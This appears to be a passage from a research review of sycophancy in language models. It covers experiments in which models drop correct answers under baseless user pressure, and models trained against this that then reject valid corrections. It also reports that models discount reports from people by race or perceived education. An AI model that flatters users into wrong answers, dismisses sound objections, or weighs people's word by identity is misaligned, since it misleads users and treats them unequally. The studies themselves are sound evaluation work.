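Models can form an internal estimate of a user's education during a conversation. In 2024, Chen and colleagues showed how to read and change this estimate in Llama-2-13b-chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a 2026 forum post, describes an experiment that used their method to test how the estimate affects disagreements.

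The experiment used 1,000 school mathematics problems. In each conversation, the model gave the right answer and the user confidently insisted on a wrong one without giving a reason. The experimenter pushed the model's internal estimate of the user's education towards "educated" or equally far towards "uneducated", or left it unchanged, and counted how often the model adopted the wrong answer. An equally strong push in a random direction had no effect.

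A commenter objected that a model should yield more to people who know what they are talking about. In response, the experimenter ran a pilot with the two answers swapped, so that the user appeared to be correcting a mistake by the model. The post gives no sample size for this pilot.

| Model's estimate of the user | Accepted a wrong objection | Accepted a correct objection |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards educated | 97% | 99.5% |
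| Left alone | 62% | 86% |
| Pushed towards uneducated | 39% | 64% |

The model rejected 36% of correct objections from users it took to be less educated, compared with 0.5% from users it took to be educated. These users differed only in education, and none of them gave an argument.

However, users gained little when the model took them to be educated. It accepted almost everything they said, so its agreement was almost no evidence that they were right. It was more selective with users it took to be less educated. Fricker describes a professor who asks an admiring junior colleague to criticise a draft and gets only gentle comments. The colleague's admiration deprives the professor of useful criticism, as the model's deference would deprive an educated user of correction after a mistake.

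The extra deference would improve the model's accuracy only if educated users were right in more than about 62% of their disagreements with it. For every 100 correct objections, the model corrected 35.5 more answers in the "educated" setting than in the "uneducated" one, but for every 100 wrong objections, it gave up 58 more right answers.

The experimenter replied to the commenter that arithmetic is easy to check, so the final answer should depend on the check and not on who the user is. The model's replies were shortest in the condition where it gave in most often, which suggests it didn't check. But the model can't check a farmer's claim about the lower half of an Iowa field, so it has to estimate how reliable he is. His schooling is a poor basis for that estimate, and his years working the field would be a better one.

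Other commenters doubted that the result applies to current models. One suggested that these problems may be hard for Llama 2, which would make deference to an educated person reasonable, and said that frontier models don't behave this way. Another gave the challenge to Claude Opus 5, which checked the sum and kept its answer. This shows that a current model can resist a baseless objection, but not that it treats all users alike, because it is only one reply and nobody altered the model's estimate of the user's education. The experimenter agreed that newer models need testing.

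### Users who claim expertise

Telling a model about one's expertise may have much less effect than changing its internal estimate of that expertise. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user said they believed one of the wrong answers. In some versions, the user also claimed to be a beginner, intermediate or advanced (a professor, for example).

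When users gave only an opinion, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. The claimed level of expertise changed a model's rate by at most 4.4%. Wang and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity was much the same whether users claimed to be beginners, intermediates or experts, which suggests that the claim had little effect on how the models processed the question.

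This fits the Llama 2 result if a one-line claim barely changes a model's estimate of the user, while directly adjusting the model's internals changes it a lot. The models also differed, and Wang and colleagues tested only small ones, with about 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Either way, the Llama figures may exaggerate what happens in ordinary conversations, where nobody makes such adjustments.

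Wang and colleagues tested only wrong opinions, and found that a professor's were about as persuasive to models as a beginner's. They did not test whether a beginner's correct objection would be as persuasive as a professor's. Models also agreed more when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt used "They believe". If that holds more widely, a farmer who states his own view may have an advantage over one whose view somebody else reports, whatever his qualifications.

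### Reports that models set aside

*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) measured how models treat a report they can't check. In the study's game, one urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model has to judge which urn the chips are coming from. The model sees one chip, and another participant draws a second chip and reports its colour. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told this, so it has to estimate how reliable the participant is.

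The researchers kept the chips and reports the same and changed only the description of the participant, such as "a Black male professor" or "another participant, who is left-handed". They ran 6,600 sessions with six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, testing most of the models at two levels of reasoning effort.

A reliability of 0.5 means the report carries no information. If one urn has 70% red chips and the other has 30%, a report of a red chip from a participant who reports colors correctly 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. A model that sets the reliability at 0.5 treats the ratio as 1 and ignores the report. Models often chose exactly 0.5 but almost never a value slightly above it, so the choice seems to reflect a separate decision not to judge the participant, not just strong distrust.

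| Model | Ignored, Black participant | Ignored, white participant | Reliability otherwise, Black participant | Reliability otherwise, white participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

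GPT-5.6 Luna had by far the largest gap. When it did judge Black participants, it rated them slightly more reliable than white ones, so an audit that left out the ignored reports would have found a small bias in their favour. But across all sessions, it gave Black participants an average reliability of 0.69 and white participants 0.78. The pattern did not hold for every model. Terra ignored white participants more often, Opus 5 ignored nobody, and the differences for Haiku and Sonnet were not significant.

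Arnold and colleagues think that developers' efforts to prevent discrimination caused the gap. A model trained not to judge people by race can either disregard a person's race or avoid judging the person at all, and in the second case it loses the information in that person's report. In one session, Luna wrote that it would not adjust the reliability for a Black professor's race, gender or profession, and then set the reliability at 0.5. If Arnold and colleagues are right, the gap comes from an attempt to correct prejudice, which is the opposite of what the argument about training text predicts.

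The explanation doesn't account for all the results. Irrelevant details such as being left-handed also made models ignore more reports. Luna at high effort ignored 67% of reports from "an Indigenous participant", the highest rate for any single word for race or nationality. Yet it mentioned identity in only 3% of its explanations for ignoring them, compared with 65% for "Black". With only 30 sessions per description, the true rate for "Indigenous" could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 81%.

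Simple instructions made Luna ignore more reports. Telling it at low effort that the participant's reports were not always accurate raised the share it ignored from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white ones. When told to treat the description as irrelevant, it ignored between 63% and 93% of reports from every group.

Giving the model evidence about the participant worked better. In a longer version of the game, the researchers scored each estimate of reliability and showed the model after every round whether the report had been true. By the last of twelve rounds, the gap between Black and white participants with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations. Scoring the estimates without showing whether the reports were true backfired for Luna, which then ignored nearly every report.

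Only the participant could see the chip's colour, so the game is direct evidence that a description can make some models disregard what only another person knows. But the participant was a third party rather than the user, and reporting a colour takes no skill or experience.

### Dialect speakers, patients and Indigenous people

Most research on these groups examines what models write about them or how well models serve them, not how much weight models give to what they say. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that models favour standard American English even when the user writes in African American English, so they may replace the user's wording when they edit or continue a text. Kay and colleagues discuss AI-generated pictures in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors smile at the camera like modern Americans. Both are faults in models' output, and neither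 involves a person disputing an answer.

Other studies compare the answers that different users get. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues put user profiles before factual questions. Models answered less accurately when the profile described someone as less proficient in English, less educated or from outside the United States. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that clues to identity in users' writing changed models' medical advice for the same symptoms, and that models recommended lower salaries for job applicants who were not white. A model that gives someone a worse answer might also discount their objections, but these studies didn't test that.

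No published experiment appears to have had users raise the same objection in African American English and in standard English. Fricker thinks an accent can significantly affect credibility, especially when people speak only once, and dialect is the nearest equivalent in writing. Some versions of such an experiment would also have to state the user's race, because in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 12B refused requests far more often when a profile named the user's race than when only dialect suggested it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) makes the more general point that conclusions about bias depend on which cue is used.

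The existing argument about patients concerns doctors who use algorithms. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (2023) considers software that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Doctors may believe the score over the patient's own account without good reason, and a misleading pattern in the data could give a high score to someone who has not misused the drugs. The paper's main concern is patients from disadvantaged groups. No published test appears to show how a language model itself weighs a patient's first-hand account against a medical guideline when the patient's past accuracy is known.

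Indigenous knowledge has had no such test either. In the urn game, "an Indigenous participant" reported the colour of a chip like everyone else, so the result concerns only the effect of the word "Indigenous". Guan's experiments come closer in one respect, because some Indigenous communities explain accurate knowledge of a place in spiritual terms. In the invented village, models gave less weight to what a reliable forecaster said about natural causes when he credited a river spirit. But Guan never described the villagers as Indigenous, and tested beliefs about spirits in only one imaginary place.

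That discount can depend on the setting. In another version, Guan told the models that they had lived in the village all their lives and that everyone there knew the spirits were real. Without that framing, Qwen3.5 had given the forecaster a 26-point advantage on natural causes when he credited a measuring post and 14 points when he credited the spirit. In the village version, his advantage was larger when he credited the spirit (about 18 points) than when he credited the post (about 3). Qwen answered each prompt in this version only once, so the figures are uncertain, and the model may simply have been playing a villager.

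Another of Guan's experiments is relevant to knowledge that its holder can't explain. Six models answered as if they were individual people from an earlier survey. Each model started from a scientific belief that the person held without knowing the mechanism behind it, and was then told that a trusted expert shared the belief but called the mechanism "a mystery". The models' confidence fell by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.1 for the real people. The models' confidence in religious beliefs hardly changed, although people's fell by 0.6. If models respond the same way when they aren't role-playing, a healer who knows that a plant works but not why could lose credibility with a model by admitting it, even if the model had treated the healer as reliable.

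## Why reducing sycophancy can reduce acceptance of correction

A healer who can't say why a plant works and a user who simply insists on a wrong answer both give a model nothing to check. Researchers have tried many ways to make models resist the insistent user. If these methods teach a model to resist anyone who offers no proof, it will also resist the healer and the Iowa farmer. Two studies from 2026 tested a simpler version of this worry, and both found that models that give in less to users are often also less likely to accept good evidence.

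### Separating pressure from evidence

In the two-turn test by Ma and colleagues, if the model's first answer was right, the user pressed it to change the answer without giving evidence. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a passage supporting the correct answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own view. The test scores the two cases separately, so a model that never changes its answer can't do well on both.

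The questions came from four existing sets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, PopQA asks about little-known people, places and works, EX-FEVER asks whether factual claims are true or false, and AQuA consists of algebra problems in words. The passages came from Wikipedia or from explanations supplied with the datasets. Averaged over the four sets, the models scored as follows before any extra training:

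| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a note | Corrected it when the user "thinks" the same passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

On average, every model used the passage less when it was presented as the user's view than as a note, but the gap varied widely between datasets. It was 21 to 36 points on EX-FEVER, while on TruthfulQA the user's version did slightly better than the note in all four models.

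Of the four sets, PopQA is the closest to knowledge that training covered thinly, since the models answered only 22 to 35% of its questions correctly on their own. If models discounted users most where their own training was thin, PopQA should have had the widest gap. Its gap ranged from 0.5 to 16 points, and in each model it was narrower than the gap on EX-FEVER. The comparison is loose, because PopQA answers are names and EX-FEVER answers are "true" or "false", but it does not support the fourth part of the claim.

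### Training a model to hold its ground

The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, a method that takes pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. One set of pairs favoured keeping a right answer when the user pushed. A second set favoured switching to the right answer after reading evidence. They trained one copy of each model on the first set, one on the second and one on both. For Llama-3.1-8B, the changes on new questions were, in percentage points:

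| Questions | Training | Giving in to pressure | Correcting after a note | Correcting after the user's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Resist pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
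| AQuA | Resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

The worst damage was on EX-FEVER. Subtracting these changes from the model's earlier rates suggests that, after training to resist pressure, it still gave in about 58% of the time but used good evidence from the user only about 8% of the time. These figures are approximate because the earlier rates come from a different half of the questions. The model's accuracy without a second turn also fell by 7 points, so the training did some general harm too.

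The algebra result matters more for the farmer. After training, the model corrected itself 18 points less often when a worked solution came as a note, and 53 points less often when the same solution came as the user's own view. Because the solution was identical, a general reluctance to update can't explain the difference. Training against pressure seems to have made this model discount users in particular. On EX-FEVER, however, Llama-3.2-3B's response to notes fell more (18 points) than its response to users (12 points).

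On PopQA, by contrast, the same training made Llama-3.1-8B give in less often and accept correction more often, so the loss of about 50 points on EX-FEVER is an extreme case. Across the three models that learned to give in less, acceptance of correction fell under at least one of the two framings in nine of twelve combinations of model and question set. That count includes declines of any size, such as the 3-point fall on TruthfulQA, where the test had only about 120 questions. Qwen3-8B, which had rarely given in before the training, gave in more often afterward on all four sets.

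Training on both kinds of pairs fixed much of this problem. On EX-FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its new firmness, and its use of evidence ended slightly higher than it started. But on AQuA it gave in more than before, and Llama-3.2-3B still lost 24 points of its response to notes on EX-FEVER. The trade-off remained in seven of the sixteen combinations. It also appeared when Ma and colleagues trained the models only to imitate the preferred replies. Nine of the thirteen combinations that became firmer with that method also became worse at using evidence.

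The opposite lesson had the opposite cost. Llama-3.1-8B, trained only to use evidence, gave in to bare pressure 21 points more often on TruthfulQA.

### The same claim from a user, a friend or an expert

Shapira and colleagues studied much stronger models and didn't train them. They took exam questions that two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) could answer, and added one sentence supporting a tempting wrong option. They varied only the source of that sentence, which could be the user, a friend or stranger, a professor, a textbook, several sources in agreement, or a lookup tool that the model itself had called. In other prompts, an unnamed source had a stated accuracy of 20, 50 or 90%.

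The models followed credible sources more often than they followed the user, and they followed the unnamed source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer. When the user reported a lookup tool's result, it influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own output did. If that carries over to farming, the Iowa farmer would be more likely to persuade the model by quoting a moisture reading than by saying that the ground is wet.

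Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models' deference was flattery by telling a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases, and separate checks confirmed that the models had understood who would see the answer. This suggests that the deference is less a form of flattery than a tendency to treat whatever is in the prompt as evidence.

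That account fits less well with the finding that an unsupported claim moved models more when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or stranger, even though none of them had credentials. Models therefore give a claim some extra weight just because it comes from the user, which counts against any simple view that models look down on users.

The adoption rates for Opus 5 (21% from the user and 27% from credible sources) and Sonnet 5 (78% and 98%) come from a different mix of questions. In half of them, the model's first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, and in the other half it was the reverse. Each figure averages the two halves, so a model that accepted every right suggestion and no wrong one would score 50%.

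The figures give equal weight to right and wrong suggestions, so Sonnet 5's 98% means it accepted at least 96% of the wrong suggestions from credible sources. Opus 5's 27% means it turned down at least 46% of the right suggestions from credible sources, and it turned down at least 58% of those from users. The 27% average doesn't show whether Opus 5 accepted 54% of the right suggestions and none of the wrong ones, which would be impressive, or 27% of each, which would show no judgment.

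Opus 5 may also have resisted everyone because it was surer of its answers. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues kept the model the same and added a system prompt warning it against agreeing too easily with the user. The prompt didn't mention experts or textbooks, yet models followed them less as well as following users less, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the four leading models). Such a prompt can also reduce accuracy. With one version, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 22% of the time instead of 57% on one set of questions, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 57% to 36%.

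### What the two behaviours share inside a model

Both teams also looked for a common cause inside small open models. Ma and colleagues studied neurons and attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. They used attribution patching, which estimates how much the change in each component's activity after a message arrives pushes the model towards the right or the wrong answer. On TruthfulQA, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons that mattered most for giving in were also among the 50 that mattered most for using evidence. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35. Two random selections would share almost none.

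The researchers checked whether these components affected the answers by copying the components' activity from a conversation with feedback into one without it. On PopQA, copying the top 5,000 reproduced 63 to 85% of the feedback's effect. This shows that the components matter for each behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether the behaviours share a cause, because any component that helps turn a preference into an answer would probably be on both lists.

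Ma and colleagues also compared steering directions, which they computed as the average change that one kind of message makes to the model's internal activity. Adding or subtracting this change can shift the model's behaviour. The directions for pressure and for evidence were similar in every model and question set, with cosines from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

*Room to Reconsider* gives a reason to distrust such numbers. It first found a cosine of 0.785 between its directions for abandoning right answers and for correcting wrong ones, but withdrew the measure because randomly shuffled labels gave cosines of 0.6 to 0.9. Ma and colleagues computed their directions differently, by comparing each kind of message with no message at all. Their directions could be similar partly because both include the effect of receiving any second message.

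Shapira and colleagues have better evidence, because they intervened on one behaviour and measured the other. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they looked for weights whose removal should make sycophantic answers less likely without disturbing ordinary ones, and pruned (set to zero) 1,000 out of billions. On prompts worded like those used to select the weights, Llama then gave in 38% of the time instead of 57%, and Qwen 29% instead of 51%. Other abilities were largely unchanged, and removing 1,000 similar weights at random had almost no effect.

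The selection had involved no experts, textbooks or correct suggestions, but the pruned models responded less to all three. The table gives the average shift in log-odds towards an answer that someone asserted, or away from one that someone doubted. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Message | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
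| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User doubts the model's wrong answer | 1.59 | 1.32 | 11.71 | 7.63 |
| User doubts the model's right answer | 3.33 | 2.97 | 14.05 | 8.53 |

An intervention against sycophancy made Llama worse at telling users' correct claims from their wrong ones. It reduced the effect of a user's correct assertion by half, but the effect of a wrong one by only about a third. In Qwen, it reduced the effect of correct assertions by 30% and of wrong ones by 42%, so that model became slightly better at telling them apart.

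The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, and 30 to 39% of the weights were the same as before. By comparison, about 1% are shared with weights for recalling facts, and 70 to 85% recur when they rerun the sycophancy selection on new examples. The two behaviours share some of their mechanism, probably less than half.

### Evidence that they can come apart

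How a model responds to an objection seems to depend a lot on how long its reply can be. In *Room to Reconsider*, the user said only that the answer didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure. When its reply was limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, even an objection that identified no error prompted the model to do the work again. It abandoned 14% of its right answers and corrected 43% of its wrong ones, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points.

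The paper then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict when the model would correct a wrong answer. The probe also helped to predict when the model would abandon a right answer, but only when replies were short, not when the model could finish its reasoning. So part of the common mechanism may appear only when a model has to answer at once. In their tests of the leading models, Shapira and colleagues always asked for only the letter of the chosen option, which may have strengthened the link they found.

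Steering experiments give conflicting evidence about how separable sycophancy and acceptance of correction are. In *Room to Reconsider*, steering Qwen3-4B stopped it from ever giving in when it had to answer without reasoning, but corrections fell from 14% to 1.5%. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B away from agreement. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took, but by only 14% on established facts, such as that the Earth is round. When Ma and colleagues removed the overlap between their two directions before steering, the number of settings that improved results rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, though many of these gains amount to one or two questions.

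*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) found a much cleaner separation between agreeing with a user's false claims and other behaviours. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the representations of agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one were almost the same (cosine similarity 0.99), but by layer 25 they were nearly unrelated (0.07). Steering changed agreement with false claims by 17 points on average and the other behaviours by about 1 point.

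This is good evidence that a model can resist false claims and still accept true ones, but the main experiments used only questions that the model could already answer, such as simple sums. On such questions, the later layers could be separating claims that match what the model knows from claims that don't. That would not help the model judge claims about things its training did not cover, such as the lower half of a field. Longer reasoning has the same limit, since Qwen3-4B could fix its mistakes only by using knowledge it already had.

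### Objections that come without evidence

Ma and colleagues supplied evidence as text, while Shapira and colleagues supplied it mostly as a label, such as "professor" or "90% accurate". The farmer has one sentence and no label, so in either study his objection would most resemble the pressure without evidence that a good model is supposed to resist.

In Ma and colleagues' training data, users without evidence objected only when the model was right, so their objections had a likelihood ratio of zero. The examples with evidence don't change this, because they teach the model that people who object are right if they have a supporting passage and wrong if they don't. A model that learned this perfectly would pass both halves of the test and still reject every objection from someone who can't fully put what they know into words.

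Other tests build in the same assumption. In the benchmark from *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the user's opinion never affects which answer counts as right. The paper's method has a model mark which words in a prompt are pressure and which are information, then weakens the first and strengthens the second. The farmer's "it always does" could be marked as either.

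Rejecting a few good objections may do little harm when the model can check the answer itself. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 school mathematics problems with right or wrong hints. Ordinary methods of self-correction accepted every right hint and 8 to 11% of the wrong ones. A stricter method accepted no wrong hints but rejected 12% of the right ones. When the model rejected a hint, it solved the problem again, which mainly took extra computing time. The farmer's model can't work out the answer again in this way. If every right hint it rejected led to a bad answer, the stricter method would reduce bad answers overall only if fewer than about 39% of hints were right.

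Still, a model that becomes less responsive to users doesn't necessarily undervalue what they say, because it may have overvalued it before. Before pruning, a user's correct but unsupported assertion multiplied Llama's odds on that answer by about 370. On a question with four options, that would be justified if the user were right 99% of the time. After pruning, the factor was about 19, which would be justified if the user were right 86% of the time. Pruning halved Llama's response, measured in log-odds, but the response was still generous for a user of unknown reliability.

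The farmer's objection is closer to a user saying an answer is wrong without offering another. When Llama was wrong and users objected this way, the odds against its answer rose by a factor of 4.9 before pruning and 3.7 afterwards. In the invented example, the farmer's objection justified a factor of 4.5, and anything above 1.33 was enough to stop the plan. On these numbers, pruning would have made Llama undervalue his objection slightly without changing its advice. But Llama was very compliant. Opus 5 already rejected most of users' correct suggestions, so a similar reduction there could do far more harm.

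The farmer could try to supply the missing label by saying that he has been right in nine springs out of ten. Stated accuracy did raise the weight that models gave to an independent source. But neither study had users describe their own record, and Wang and colleagues found that a user's claim to be an expert had almost no effect on small models.

Developers have learned to make models firm. In Apostolakis and colleagues' tutoring test, GPT-6 Astra kept to a correct solution 96.5% of the time when the student insisted that it was wrong, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so 92.5% of the time. But a model can work out the forces in a truss itself, so it doesn't need to rely on the student's word. The argument about unfamiliar expertise still lacks evidence that firmness learned on such problems carries over to problems the model can't check. Testing this would require versions of a current model from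 before and after its training against sycophancy, and people with known track records who object to both without giving a reason.

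## Training models to weigh objections by their evidence

The Iowa farmer needs more than firmness from a model. A good model would accept sound objections and resist empty ones. When it couldn't tell which it had received, it would ask a question or look for a way to check. A sound objection doesn't have to come with an argument, because the track record of the person who raises it is also evidence.

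### What the rate of changed answers leaves out

Many tests report the share of answers a model changes after a user objects. Huang and Zhang call this the flip rate and point out that it doesn't distinguish between correcting a wrong answer and abandoning a right one. For example, three models might each face 100 objections. In 50 cases the model is wrong and the objection would correct it, and in the other 50 the model is right and the objection has no merit.

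| Model | Sound objections accepted | Empty objections accepted | Answers changed | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% | 90 |
| B | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 50 |
| C | 5 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50% | 10 |

All three have the same flip rate, but only A is selective. If training cut A's flip rate to 10% by making it reject 40 more sound objections, its right answers would fall from 90 to 50, yet a test that counted only changed answers would record an improvement.

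Models differ in whether they give up wrong answers more readily than right ones when a user disagrees. Huang and Zhang asked models to follow a short program that repeatedly updates two counters and say whether one counter would end above a threshold. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

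Sonnet often redid the calculation when challenged. The share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% without pushback to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite challenges, and most of those replies reached the right answer. When Haiku replied to the confident opinion without showing working, it changed its answer 98% of the time. But when the researchers gave Sonnet a derivation with one wrong step as its own earlier answer, it abandoned the wrong answer less often under mild and strong disputes than when it had only stated the wrong value.

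Some newer benchmarks score both kinds of change. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) tested seven assistants on "correction selectivity", which means accepting correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones, and found that a model's willingness to change its answer did not by itself make it selective. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels whether each user claim is valid, so that a grader doesn't mistake warranted agreement for sycophancy. This requires someone to know whether the claim is valid, and for the farmer's objection, someone could learn that only from what happened to the lower half of his field.

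A model can also respond to the appearance of evidence. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) found that models switched to right answers most often after simple rebuttals, and to wrong answers most often after rebuttals with citations. Training a model to accept whatever looks well supported would favour people who can cite something over people like the farmer, and it wouldn't necessarily make the model more accurate.

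### Rewarding each step of reasoning

Training on a mixture of sources, or on both pressure and evidence, made some small models more selective, but with mixed results. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tried to improve how a model reasons about a user's claim before it answers. Their method, SMART, first collects many lines of reasoning and then trains the model on them:

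1. The model starts with a question that contains a user's mistaken claim, or with its own right answer and a user's challenge to it.
2. It considers several ways to begin the next step of its reasoning. It keeps the smallest set of first tokens whose combined probability exceeds 90%, so it explores more branches when it is uncertain.
3. It chooses a branch to continue, favouring branches that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. Uncertainty increases the preference for exploring.
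4. It follows that branch to a final answer. The procedure scores the answer and each step, then uses the scores to guide further searching.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the steps that scored well more probable, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

The score has two parts:

*progress reward = uncertainty before a step − uncertainty after it*

*total reward = sum of the progress rewards + 1 if the final answer is right*

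The method measures uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when the model is certain. A model divided equally between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit. If a step of reasoning leaves it 90% sure of one answer, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and the step's reward is 0.53 before rescaling. A step that made the model confident of a wrong answer could also lower its entropy, so the method still needs the final reward, which requires someone to know the right answer.

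Beigi and colleagues tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. To check for over-correction (rejecting valid information from users), they collected 1,000 cases in which the models had first answered wrongly. They then added a user who gave the correct answer but said they were unsure. The table gives the range across the three models and shows how often the models answered correctly when the user's claim was wrong.

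| Method | Right answers despite a user's wrong claim | Valid corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to think step by step | 4–9% | 61–75% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with wrong claims | 20–24% | 27–47% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 28–37% | 36–50% |
| SMART | 43–50% | 65–80% |

The models fine-tuned only to resist users rejected more than half of the valid corrections, and wrong claims still often misled them. Without any misleading claim, the original models answered 48 to 57% of the questions correctly, so SMART recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to wrong claims.

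The models that used only the step-by-step prompt accepted valid corrections about as often as the SMART models. SMART therefore seems to have preserved the models' openness to correction more than increased it, while making them much harder to mislead. Beigi and colleagues did not report how often the original models accepted valid corrections without that prompt, which would have been the fairest comparison.

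The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of pressure. Llama 2 answered 51.6% of questions correctly after the standard challenge, but 38.9% when the user worded the challenge differently. On questions that included mistaken claims, it was correct 48.4% of the time after training on such questions, but 35.2% after training only on challenges to right answers. These are old, small models, and a farmer's unexplained objection differs more from the training examples than a reworded challenge does.

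The farmer's model could still benefit from reasoning about what its planting calendar covers. That reasoning might show that the dates apply to central Iowa as a whole and don't account for low ground in one field. After that, more reasoning can't show whether the lower half of the field will drain, so the model wouldn't be justified in becoming more certain.

Other methods don't need known answers because they train a model to be consistent with itself. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to models they had deliberately made sycophantic. Depending on the method, only 12 to 42% of the runs reduced sycophancy, and most of the others increased it.

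One of these methods trains a model to give the same answer when the user states an opinion as it gives when the user doesn't. This makes sense if the opinion carries no information. In the farmer's case, it would teach the model to recommend the same planting date whether or not he objected, as if his objection had a likelihood ratio of 1.

### Room to reason before replying

Whether a challenged model corrects its wrong answers or abandons its right ones may depend largely on how long it can think. In *Room to Reconsider*, a longer reply limit helped both Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-8B. A bare challenge lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 2.6 points with the shorter limit but raised it by 3.8 points with the longer one. On a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned 3.6% of its right answers at both limits, but it corrected 50% of its wrong ones with the longer limit and 21% with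 the shorter one.

Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how often the model was right at first:

*change in accuracy = share wrong at first × correction rate − share right at first × surrender rate*

For Qwen3-4B with longer replies to general knowledge questions, this gives 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, or 5.7 points. A more accurate model has more right answers to abandon. OLMo-2 7B, another open model, started with 77% of the science questions right. It corrected 37% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, though a fall that small could be due to chance.

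The formula assumes that users challenge right and wrong answers equally often, as they did in the experiment. Under that assumption, challenging a model that is right 95% of the time would help only if the model corrected wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandoned right ones. If users' objections were as informative as the farmer's, with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, that threshold would fall to about 4.2 times.

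The study tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, using one challenge that contained no information, so it can't show how longer reasoning affects a response to someone who has knowledge the model lacks. Even with the longer limit, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers it had given with at least 90% confidence. An instruction in the system prompt not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect when replies were short.

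*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) shows more precisely when reasoning helps. Hussain and Nielbo told 23 open models that several other AI models unanimously backed a different answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They measured resistance (how often a model kept a correct answer) and receptivity (how often it replaced a wrong answer with the correct one).

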